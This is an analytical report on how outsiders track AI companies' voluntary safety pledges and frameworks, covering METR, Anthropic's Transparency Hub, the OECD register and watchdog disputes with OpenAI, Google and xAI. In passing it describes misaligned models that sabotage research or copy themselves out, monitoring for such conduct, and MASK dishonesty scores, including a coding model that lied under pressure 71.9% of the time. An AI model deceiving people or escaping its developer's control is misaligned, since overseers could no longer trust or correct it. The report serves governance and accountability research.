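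In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores were low, though the researchers accept that this may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They also found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them, which matters more to outsiders than the low scores. Counting frameworks is a reasonable way to check whether signatories kept their promise to publish, but it can't show whether they kept the rest of the pledge.

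The companies that received low marks have said little about them in public. The Midas Project's announcement quotes two of its own staff and none of the companies it graded. The closest thing to a reply is Mistral's objection to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which it also made to the news agency AFP, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The objection may be a fair criticism of the index as a whole, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

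### A stale index or a stale copy?

A stored copy of METR's index dated 17 November 2025 has three outdated entries. It lists OpenAI's framework as a "Beta", marks xAI's as a draft and includes Nvidia among the companies that had not published a framework. A METR page from 6 December has none of these errors. Either METR had let the index go out of date and corrected all three entries within three weeks, or the stored copy was much older than its date.

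The error is more likely in the copy. The search engine dates the same text to 14 March 2025, eight months earlier. Other researchers were already using a total of twelve publishers in November, which is hard to reconcile with a list that left out Nvidia. The November date probably records when a service retrieved or processed its copy, rather than when METR last displayed that text. An outsider who relied on that date would have accused METR of neglect and Nvidia of breaking a promise, and would probably have been wrong about both.

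A second case is harder to resolve. In a copy dated 10 June 2026, METR's redesigned index lists version 3.1 as Anthropic's current policy. But METR's *Published company policies*, as it stood on 19 November 2026, dates version 3.2 to April and version 3.3 to May. METR may have been slow to update the index, or the copy may again have been older than its date. We would need a second copy from the same week to tell which.

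By November 2026 the live index listed version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and linked to eight earlier versions, going back to September 2023. This is much more useful than a list that links only to the latest version, because a reader can open the policy that was in force on a given date and compare it with its replacement without relying on someone having saved a copy.

METR's *Common Elements* report is more out of date than its index. In November 2026 it still analysed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had replaced in February. It also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. These are the four companies that the Future of Life Institute criticised for retreating from their pledges to pause, some of which now depend on what competitors do. The report is labelled as a December 2025 version, but readers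 who take it as current may think these pledges are stronger than they are.

The count of twelve didn't change when the companies weakened these promises, and it is unclear whether weakening them broke the Seoul pledge. Signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. A critic could argue that a company which will pause only if its rivals do has abandoned that commitment, but the commitment is in one of the pledge's eight paragraphs, all of which the pledge treats as approaches that may evolve. The wording therefore favours a company that announced and explained the change over one that made it quietly. To tell which a company did, an outsider needs the old and new versions and the explanation that came with the change. METR's version history has the versions for Anthropic, but the UK page, AGORA and the Midas Project's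 2025 grades don't help with this.

### The New Delhi commitments

The next joint pledge from a global AI summit is harder to look up. On 19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced voluntary commitments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Most reports call them the "New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments", but The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) omits "Impact".

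*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the two commitments. Companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems, so that policymakers and researchers can study the effects on jobs and the economy. They also agreed to strengthen the testing of their systems in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. Such testing matters for safety because a model that behaves well in English may not do so in other languages. But neither commitment deals with the severe risks that are the focus of the Seoul pledge. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these were in the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who sat on the review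 panel for the institute's 2026 index, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

A written text of the commitments probably exists, because Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* refers to them by their individual titles. Press coverage can convey what companies broadly agreed to do, but it is a poor substitute for the text, because an outsider checking compliance needs to know how often companies must publish their findings, how much detail they must include and whether there is a deadline.

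The biggest gap is the names of the signatories. Nolan refers to Indian companies and "global frontier AI firms" without naming any. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) quotes the minister giving "Sarvam, Bharatjan, Yani and Soket" as examples of the Indian participants. "Bharatjan" and "Yani" are probably mishearings of BharatGen and Gnani, two Indian AI developers, so a search for the names as printed could fail. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google attended the summit, but their attendance doesn't show that either company signed.

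There also seems to be no tracker for the New Delhi commitments. The Future of Life Institute's index would be a natural place for one, since it already records which companies signed the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, but its July 2026 edition, published five months after the New Delhi summit, has no indicator for them. Anyone starting a tracker would first need the official list of signatories to know which companies are supposed to report publicly on how people use their systems.

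## Anthropic's own list of commitments and the OECD register

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a group of pages about its safety practices, includes a public page that lists the joint pledges the company has signed and describes what it does to meet them. Readers can use the page to settle questions that governments leave open, such as whether Anthropic joined the New Delhi commitments. But Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, and in March 2025 the 2023 White House commitments disappeared from it. The next month Anthropic filed a report with an international register, and several answers in the report only refer readers to that page.

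### One page for eight pledges

In *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, Swift (2024) counted 72 promises on Anthropic's commitments page when it appeared in November 2024. Anthropic had made them over the previous 16 months, going back to July 2023, when it signed the White House pledge. Its policy chief said the page could be a first step toward setting standards for AI providers.

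In a copy that Anthropic (2024) dated 19 November, the page ends with a list of eight sets of commitments:

1. the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers
2. the Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety
3. the Seoul AI Business Pledge
4. the 2023 White House commitments
5. the Munich accord on AI and elections
6. principles from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, for preventing child sexual abuse
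7. a separate White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse
8. the Christchurch Call, on terrorist and extremist content

Swift's figure of 72 presumably counts the individual promises within these sets.

Anthropic arranged the rest of the page by theme. It describes its practices under 19 headings, each followed by a line called "Related Commitments" that names the pledges the work supports. This layout lets Anthropic describe its red-teaming once and credit it to several overlapping pledges.

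The G7 code appears in 12 of the 19 lines and the Seoul AI Business Pledge in 10. The 2023 White House commitments appear in none. Searching the page for "White House" turns up a match under image-based sexual abuse, but it refers to a different White House pledge.

The missing label doesn't mean that Anthropic had nothing to report. A reader who already knew the eight White House commitments could match them to the page's headings by hand:

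| White House commitment | Closest heading on the page | Pledges Anthropic names there |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and External Risk Assessments | G7 code, both Seoul pledges |
| Information sharing | Information Sharing on Risks and Threats | G7 code, both Seoul pledges |
| Model-weight security | Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards | G7 code |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | Post-Deployment Monitoring | G7 code |
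| Watermarking and provenance | Transparency of AI Generation | G7 code, Seoul AI Business Pledge |
| Public reporting | Public Report on AI Systems | G7 code, both Seoul pledges |
| Research on societal risks | Public Benefit Research and Support | G7 code, Seoul AI Business Pledge |
| Society's greatest challenges | Public Benefit Research and Support | G7 code, Seoul AI Business Pledge |

Some of these matches are debatable, which is a good reason for the company to make them itself. If Anthropic had named the White House pledge beside its cybersecurity work, for example, it would have been claiming that this work protects model weights, and outsiders could have tested that claim.

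### The removal in March 2025

On 27 February 2025 Anthropic (2025) launched the Transparency Hub, which it described as a "unified framework" for the many kinds of documentation that different pledges require. Its older commitments page became part of the hub. A week later, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the 2023 White House commitments were gone. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had just graded the Seoul signatories, had noticed the change and posted about it on X.

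Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the thread, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion". He added that the company was working on a fix and still followed the White House commitments. People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal was unintentional. He doesn't say so in the words it quotes, and a company can delete a passage on purpose without changing its policy.

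An accident is plausible, because Anthropic had relaunched the page only days earlier and entries can get lost in a redesign. The other White House pledge, on image-based sexual abuse, also dated from Joe Biden's presidency and stayed on the page, so Anthropic wasn't deleting everything from his administration. But the timing fits a political explanation too. President Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the 2023 pledge covers bias and discrimination, which the Trump administration had dropped from its AI policy. The pledge that stayed was on a much less controversial subject. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

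The article's headline could also mislead readers about what had changed. It refers to commitments on bias and discrimination, but the missing entry covered the whole pledge, including security testing and watermarking.

Clark's reply on social media established that Anthropic still considered itself bound. But for a while it was the best evidence of this, and the company's official list implied the opposite. A customer or legislator's aide who consulted only the list would have reached the wrong conclusion.

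### What became of the fix

In the remarks the article quotes, Clark didn't describe the fix or give a date for it. The 28 August version of the page (Anthropic, 2025) lists the White House commitments again, in fourth place. None of its "Related Commitments" lines mentions them. The page has no note about the removal, so someone who first visited it that August would have had no reason to suspect that the entry had ever been missing.

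The page had 20 such lines when Anthropic last updated it on 23 July 2026, and still none named the 2023 pledge. Whether Anthropic made the fix depends on what the fix was. Anthropic had restored the entry by August 2025, but more than 16 months after the removal, this page still did not show how the company's work meets the pledge.

It is harder to tell whether the entry is still there, because a plain-text copy of the July 2026 page keeps the introduction to the closing list but loses the entries. The only way to check is to view the page in a browser. An automated service that compares text could miss a second removal for the same reason.

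It is also unclear what the page looked like before March 2025. The researchers who scored the White House pledge praised Anthropic for matching its actions to each of its commitments, but the copy dated 19 November 2024 does not do this for the White House pledge. Either their praise was too generous or they saw a different version.

They may well have seen a different version, because the date on the copy is wrong. The copy describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a project on AI's effects on work that the company launched in February 2025. It is also titled "Transparency Hub", a name Anthropic announced at the end of that month. The text must therefore be at least three months newer than its date.

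The copy could date from the few days between the relaunch and the removal, in which case the White House pledge had no matching actions even before it disappeared. It could also date from after Anthropic restored the entry. The original page might then have had matching actions, and Anthropic might have restored only the entry in the list. An independent web archive's capture from before the relaunch could show which is right.

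### What the archived copies keep

The July 2026 page links to three archived copies, for January to June 2025, July to December 2025 and January to June 2026. The caption on the newest copy mistakenly repeats the one for July to December 2025. Readers can work out the right period from the heading above it, but the error matters because an archive is meant to show which version applied when.

Anthropic helpfully offers these copies, so readers can compare versions without relying on someone else to have saved the page. But one copy per half-year can miss changes. If the White House entry was back by the end of June 2025, it was both removed and restored within the first period, and a single copy can't show that. The archive also has nothing from 2024, so it doesn't help with the original page.

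Even a copy from the right day may be incomplete. In the 2024 and August 2025 versions, Anthropic introduces the closing list as a summary of its commitments, with the core aims of each and links to the full documents. The saved PDFs have only the eight titles, probably because readers had to click on a title on the website to see its summary. The August 2025 PDF has links on every page except the one with this list, so it is missing both the summaries and the links to the full documents.

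Another page in the hub preserves its history better. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the period each figure covers, such as 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, and links to the reports for earlier half-years, so old figures remain available. Descriptions of safety practices are harder to divide by period than counts of banned accounts, but Anthropic could still date each passage and link to the one it replaced.

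The copies are still useful, because they reveal changes that the page itself doesn't point out:

| Subject | Copy dated November 2024 | Page of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' data | By default, no training on prompts or outputs from free users, Claude Pro users or API customers | Customers "can choose to opt-out of model training" |
| Safety documents for new models | A model card or addendum "with each new model release" | Documentation "with each new model family release" |
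| Bug bounties | Two private programmes, one for model safety issues and one for security vulnerabilities | Programmes that include one for classifiers (filters that detect misuse) and one for security vulnerabilities |
| Heading for security work | "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" | "Cybersecurity Safeguards" |
| Channels for staff to raise safety concerns | None described | Three, including an anonymous one for possible violations of the company's scaling policy |
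| Reports on the risks of its AI systems | None mentioned | Every three to six months, subject to external review |

The first change is the most important. Anthropic previously did not train on users' data unless they agreed, but now at least some users have to opt out. Anthropic had apparently removed the old sentence by 28 August 2025. It may have announced the new policy prominently elsewhere, but someone who read only the current page would not learn that the company had once made a stronger promise.

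The change to safety documents may be smaller than it looks. The older copy includes a promise to publish a model card with each new model, but according to its passage on child safety, Anthropic publishes one only with each new model family. The later wording resolves this contradiction by keeping only the weaker promise. The difference matters for the White House pledge, because whether a new model needs a report under that pledge depends on how powerful it is, not on whether it belongs to a new family.

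The new heading for security work is weak evidence of a change in security, because Anthropic could have just shortened the heading. Still, protecting model weights from insiders is part of the White House pledge, so an outsider might reasonably ask why the phrase is gone. The last two rows are improvements. The promise of regular risk reports is especially useful because it has a schedule, so anyone can check whether a report is late.

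### Pledges the page helps to trace

The 2026 page also gives information that the Indian government left out. Press reports on the New Delhi commitments did not name the global AI companies that joined, but Anthropic's page lists "New Delhi Frontier AI Impact" in two of its "Related Commitments" lines. This is good evidence that Anthropic considers itself a participant.

The two lines also fit what the companies promised in New Delhi. One appears beside the Economic Index, which draws on millions of anonymised conversations and matches the promise to publish findings on how people use AI. The other appears beside a passage on testing Claude in many languages and cultural contexts, including those that existing tests neglect. Anthropic launched the Economic Index a year before the summit, so the index is evidence that the company is doing what it promised, but not that the pledge led it to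 do anything new.

The page is not a complete list of Anthropic's promises. Since at least August 2025, its passage on education has mentioned the White House's Pledge to America's Youth, but that month's closing list of eight commitments did not include it. In the 2026 version, Anthropic also promises to cover electricity price increases that its data centres may cause for consumers. That passage has no "Related Commitments" line, presumably because Anthropic made the promise alone. The page works best for finding joint pledges, and an outsider looking for promises Anthropic made alone would still have to search elsewhere.

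### The OECD register

The G7 governments agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mostly of wealthy countries, runs a register in which AI developers and other organisations can report how they manage risks. Participation is voluntary, and the answers are self-reported.

Every participant answers the same questions, so a reader should be able to compare two companies, which is almost impossible when each company designs its own page. Some questions require a description, such as how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development, while others need only a yes or no, such as whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks.

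Readers can use the register to compare companies only if the companies put their answers in it. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins with a question about how the company defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic answers only by referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub. For the question about testing, it refers them to the section on internal and external risk assessments. Another answer consists only of the names of three sections of the hub.

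When Anthropic rewrites the hub, it therefore changes its answers to the OECD without filing a new report. Its answer to the first question, which is about unreasonable risks, has lost content this way. In the copy dated November 2024, which is probably close to what readers saw in April 2025, the "Risk Identification" section explains that Anthropic sets thresholds for abilities that would present "intolerable levels of risk" under its existing safeguards. That is a reasonable answer to the question. By August 2025 Anthropic had replaced the explanation with a statement that the thresholds correspond to different levels of required protection, and the July 2026 version is similar. Someone who follows the direction today will learn which dangers have thresholds, but not what makes a risk unacceptable.

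One of the directions is also out of date, because the report refers to a section called "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats", which Anthropic has since renamed "Information Sharing on Risks". Most readers would find it anyway, but if Anthropic had deleted the section or split it in two, they could not use the register to trace it.

In all three versions of the page, the section on testing lists nine techniques that Anthropic "may employ", from red-teaming to external certification. This wording doesn't commit the company to using any of them on a particular model, and copying the text into the register would not have fixed that. A fuller answer to the OECD's question would have said which tests a model has to pass before Anthropic releases it.

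Dates in the register don't solve the problem either. The OECD has the same report on two of its sites, dated 15 April 2025 on one and 22 April on the other. Perhaps one is when Anthropic submitted it and the other is when the OECD published the collection. The dates show when Anthropic referred to its page, but not what was on it that day. By contrast, Anthropic's answer on incident reports was "Yes", which will stay on record even if the company edits its website.

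Anthropic has a fair reason for answering this way. Developers face many overlapping requests for documentation, and the company designed the hub so that it could describe its practices once. Answering every request separately would take more work, and the answers could contradict one another over time. But Anthropic could have linked to a dated PDF of the hub and kept this advantage. The OECD could also ask participants to write out their answers in full, or save a snapshot of every page they refer to. Any of these would have taken very little effort and given readers a lasting record of the company's practices in April 2025.

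Anthropic also pointed to the hub when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, surveyed developers for its safety index. Companies with a non-public whistleblowing policy had to explain briefly why it was private. Anthropic cited the hub's section on post-deployment monitoring and wrote that it expected to share more publicly "in the near future". The August 2025 version of that section describes three channels for staff to raise concerns but gives no reason for keeping the policy private. By July 2026 the passage had its own heading and almost the same text, still without a reason. Anthropic may have published more elsewhere.

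### Finding other companies' promises

If a company has no page like Anthropic's, an outsider may have to ask it what it has done. The Brennan Center (2025), a US law and policy institute, published emails from one such request. On 18 December 2024 a researcher asked Amazon's press office for a statement on its voluntary AI commitments, with a deadline of 16 January. Amazon later replied that it was still waiting for information because of several unexpected absences, and promised an answer by the following Tuesday.

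The delay may mean only that people were away, and Amazon may have had a list that its press office didn't think to send. But 17 months after Amazon signed the White House pledge, its press office could not simply send a link. Also, nobody else can see an emailed answer unless the recipient publishes it, as the Brennan Center did.

An outsider can at least compile the main joint pledges of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta from public lists of signatories. This method misses any promise that a company made alone and any pledge without a public list of signatories, such as the New Delhi commitments.

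## Watchdogs that follow changes: AI Lab Watch and Watchtower

The Midas Project, which spotted the missing entry on Anthropic's page, is one of a few small groups that follow changes in companies' promises. Software can help them by comparing saved copies of a page, but someone still has to decide what a change means. The most serious disputes these groups raised in 2025 and early 2026, with OpenAI, Google and xAI, were over what the companies' promises meant, not over edits to them. Each promise was public and easy to find.

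### How a change monitor works

A typical change monitor works like this:

1. Someone chooses the pages to watch, such as a company's safety framework, its usage policy and its list of commitments.
2. A program visits each page at a fixed interval, such as once a day, and saves a dated copy.
3. The program strips out menus, banners, page numbers and other layout, so that a redesign doesn't look like a change of policy.
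4. It compares the remaining text with the previous copy and marks every word that someone added or removed.
5. A person reads the marked passages and decides which ones matter.
6. The people who run the monitor publish those changes, ideally with both copies so that readers can check them.

A program can do most of this, but judging which changes matter is harder. In August 2025 xAI (2025) published a "Risk Management Framework", and that December xAI (2025) issued a new version called a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". The two texts differ in dozens of places, and most of the differences are trivial. For example, xAI replaced the old title's abbreviation throughout and added a hyphen to "high priority". In the December version, a footnote and a page number from the August PDF appear in the middle of a sentence about a biology test, probably because someone copied the text across.

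At least one difference is important. In August xAI focused on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the definition in California's SB 53, which covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A program that compares the two versions marks the lower casualty figure the same way it marks the changed hyphen.

Change monitors also miss any page that nobody has added to their list, and any edit that a company reverses between checks. If a page changes for two days at a random point in the week, a weekly check has a two-in-seven chance of catching it. A daily check would catch it every time and takes little more effort for a short list of pages.

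PDFs cause a different problem. If a company leaves the old file in place and publishes the new version at another address, a monitor that watches only the old file will report no change. xAI's August and December frameworks, for example, are separate files, and its June 2026 framework is on a different part of its site, so anyone watching only the August file would have missed both later versions. Watching the page that links to the frameworks, as well as the files themselves, solves this.

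A company can also break a promise without changing the text of its framework. Comparing two versions of the framework won't show that the company released a model it should have withheld. To find that out, someone has to read the framework alongside the documents for each new model.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman did this kind of reading for AI Lab Watch, which he launched in 2024. The site had a scorecard of what companies were doing about safety and a separate page listing their commitments. He wanted the list to cover commitments relevant to AI safety and extreme risks, and any other notable ones, so it could include both joint pledges and promises that a single company made in a blog post.

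It was sensible of him to ask readers for missing entries, because no one person can read everything AI companies publish. But this only works if enough readers know about the list and check it, and nobody can tell how many entries are still missing. He also pointed out good commitments that no company had made, which a change monitor can't do because it only compares existing text.

Readers can help interpret promises as well as find them. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, commenters argued about how much computing power OpenAI had promised to safety research. One comment put the minimum consistent with the promise at "quite little". Another relayed complaints from OpenAI employees that the safety team had too much computing power. Both could be right, since the first was about the promise's wording and the second about what the company was doing at the time.

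The site's weakness was that it depended on one person. Stein-Perlman wrote on the home page that he was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else. The list is still useful for older promises, but it is unlikely to cover the New Delhi commitments or the White House accord of 2026.

The notice helps, but people who arrive by another route may not see it. *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, still described the project's newsletter as "Active" and weekly nine months after its last issue.

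### Watchtower

Watchtower belongs to an organisation, the Midas Project, so it should be less likely to stop when one person moves on. The Midas Project monitors companies and aims to counter what it calls "corporate propaganda". In *Announcing The Midas Project*, the group's founder, Tyler Johnston (2024), wrote that it would use public advocacy to push companies towards stronger self-governance. Its first campaign called on Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents, to publish a safety policy.

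The group that keeps the record therefore also campaigns against some of the companies in it. Its findings may still be accurate, but this is a good reason to check them against the original documents.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, is The Midas Project's own account of its recent findings. She describes Watchtower as a dashboard that tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. For each dispute she refers readers to a full analysis on Watchtower, so an entry can contain a detailed argument as well as a record of a change. She doesn't mention who pays for the dashboard, which outsiders who plan to rely on it for years would want to know, given what happened to AI Lab Watch.

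Tracking violations makes Watchtower more useful than a plain change monitor but also makes its entries easier to dispute. People can confirm a change in wording by comparing two dated copies of a page, but to confirm a violation they also have to agree on what the wording required.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" cyber rating

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report for its new coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which it did as a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests.

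The consequences of a High rating are in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework. One column describes the risks and the next lists the safeguards. For cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires:

- security controls
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment
- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The misalignment safeguards apply to OpenAI's own use of the model, so someone who checked only the public version's protections would miss these safeguards.

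The Midas Project accused OpenAI of deploying the model without the misalignment safeguards. In a note in the system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column on risks, but the safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI can fairly argue that a safeguard is unnecessary if the risk it addresses can't arise, and the framework describes the safeguards as "risk-specific". But in another table, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomy among the claims it can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that low autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, and that OpenAI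 still has to make the case in a safeguards report. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report.

Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the model had to lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. It treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence otherwise. For cybersecurity it used a different standard of proof, treating the model as High because it couldn't rule that out.

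The two abilities also overlap. One way for a model to qualify as High is to automate a cyber operation from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. The framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that a model carries out without human direction. If OpenAI can't rule out the first, it is hard to see how it could confidently rule out the second.

The test results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

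Gallagher cites two outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) and Steven Adler, who concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. Before the dispute, in April 2025, AI Lab Watch's maintainer wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. So the Midas Project clearly didn't invent its interpretation for the dispute, though the "probably" gives OpenAI a little support. On balance, the Midas Project has the better reading of the text.

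The disagreement has legal consequences because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The Midas Project told her that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model. California's attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Neither Nolan nor Gallagher mentions a formal complaint to a regulator.

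Nolan's article is also a good example of how to record an edit. Her editors changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and added a dated note listing their changes.

OpenAI later described stronger monitoring for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model. It said that it monitors all agentic uses of Astra for misalignment, including during training, and that an alert triggers a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. This is closer to what the framework's table requires. But by then OpenAI was preparing for its higher "Critical" rating, which has stricter rules, so the change is weak evidence that the Midas Project's criticism had any effect.

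In the system card, OpenAI also promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. A change monitor would easily detect that edit, but someone would still have to decide whether to call it a clarification, as OpenAI would, or a weakening, as its critics would.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the duty to re-evaluate

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. She quotes Google's safety framework as requiring evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

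A rise of more than 50 percentage points looks material. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline than Gemini 3 Pro, because a reasoning mode usually uses more computation on each question. A high score on abstract puzzles also doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous. But the words Gallagher quotes refer to performance in general, so Google could not avoid the duty just by pointing out that the test didn't involve weapons or hacking.

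The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had also run "additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the model was safe to launch.

These two answers are hard to reconcile, because if the old evaluations were enough, it is unclear why Google ran more. Still, a cautious company might run extra tests that its framework didn't require. If Google ran suitable tests, it may have met the duty to evaluate the model, which Gallagher quotes. But the Midas Project asked about publishing the results, and the quoted words don't establish whether Google had to do that.

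A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model, which would mean that the public had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluations. The timing makes this plausible, but the inference comes from one side of the dispute. If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer was wrong or at least misleading, which would be more serious than a late model card.

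This case is weaker evidence of a broken promise than the one against OpenAI. It is still a fair complaint about transparency, because for that week outsiders could not check Google's claim that the model was safe.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI's promise had a number in it, which should have made it the easiest of the three to check. MASK is a test of honesty that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a condition for deploying a system: a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

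The framework is dated 20 August. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which xAI released even though the rate was almost 22 percentage points above the limit.

xAI gave its reason in the same model card. It intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". Elsewhere in the card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat and gave this as its reason for running most of the same tests as on its main model, Grok 4.

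Gallagher says xAI's position is that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. That is a reasonable guess at what the company meant, but the model card doesn't mention the limit. Someone who read only the card would learn that the score was high, but not that it was above xAI's own maximum.

xAI has two better defences than the one it gave. It ran the test on the model as a plain chatbot, without the coding software that it was designed to work with, so the score may not reflect how the model behaves in normal use. Gallagher's counterargument is that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do, than when it only answers questions.

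The other defence is in the last section of the framework, where xAI says that for some types of release, the benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". This could cover a coding model, but the model card doesn't compare benefits with risks, so there is no sign that xAI used this exception. If a company can rely on such a clause without saying so, the limit doesn't tell outsiders much about which models it will release.

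Of the three companies, xAI has the weakest case. The limit was a single number with no exemption for coding models, and xAI published the score that exceeded it. It deserves some credit for that, because otherwise nobody outside the company could have noticed the problem.

Other evidence about the model was available at or soon after its release. *Grok Code Fast 1*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, reported that Microsoft's own evaluations found the model less safe than others the company had evaluated and offered through the same service. Those evaluations covered safety in general, so they don't confirm the MASK score, but they make it harder to dismiss as a quirk of one test.

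xAI's later scores were close to the limit. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, that model had a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning switched on and 63% without it. Whether it passed therefore depended on the setting, and xAI's limit didn't specify one. Gallagher adds that Grok 4.1 Thinking had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but she must mean a dishonesty rate, since that is what the framework limits.

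xAI kept the limit in its December framework, even though it had already released a model that exceeded it. xAI (2026) took a different approach in the framework that came into effect on 30 June:

| Subject | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dishonesty rate on MASK | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 2 | No figure in the passages on loss of control |
| Maximum rate of answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | Less than 1 in 20 | Less than 1 in 20 | No figure in the passages on these weapons |
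| Tests named for loss of control | MASK and a test for sycophancy | MASK and a test for sycophancy | None, only "a set of benchmarks" |

The June version has more detail on process, including a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also makes release conditional on xAI finding the risks acceptable. But outsiders can no longer compare a published MASK score with a published limit.

Removing the limit may not have made xAI's models more dangerous. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch's maintainer had argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic risks from misalignment. A limit can be easy to check and still measure safety poorly. The best outcome would have been a limit on a more relevant test.

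xAI seems to have kept some version of MASK. The contents page of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". Anyone who wants to compare that model with earlier ones would first need to know what xAI rectified, because a change in the test could raise or lower the score without any change in honesty.

### Asking before the next release

In each of these disputes, outsiders could find the company's framework but didn't know how the company interpreted its promise until it had a model to release. By then the company had a strong commercial reason to choose the lenient reading, and its critics had a public accusation to defend. More frequent snapshots of the frameworks wouldn't have settled the disputes.

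Watchdogs could ask companies about unclear wording earlier. AI Lab Watch's use of "probably" pointed to unclear wording in OpenAI's framework ten months before GPT-5.3-Codex. If someone had asked OpenAI then whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, and published the answer, there would have been much less to argue about in February 2026. If the company had refused to answer, that would also have been worth recording.

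### Commercial monitors and the search for trackers

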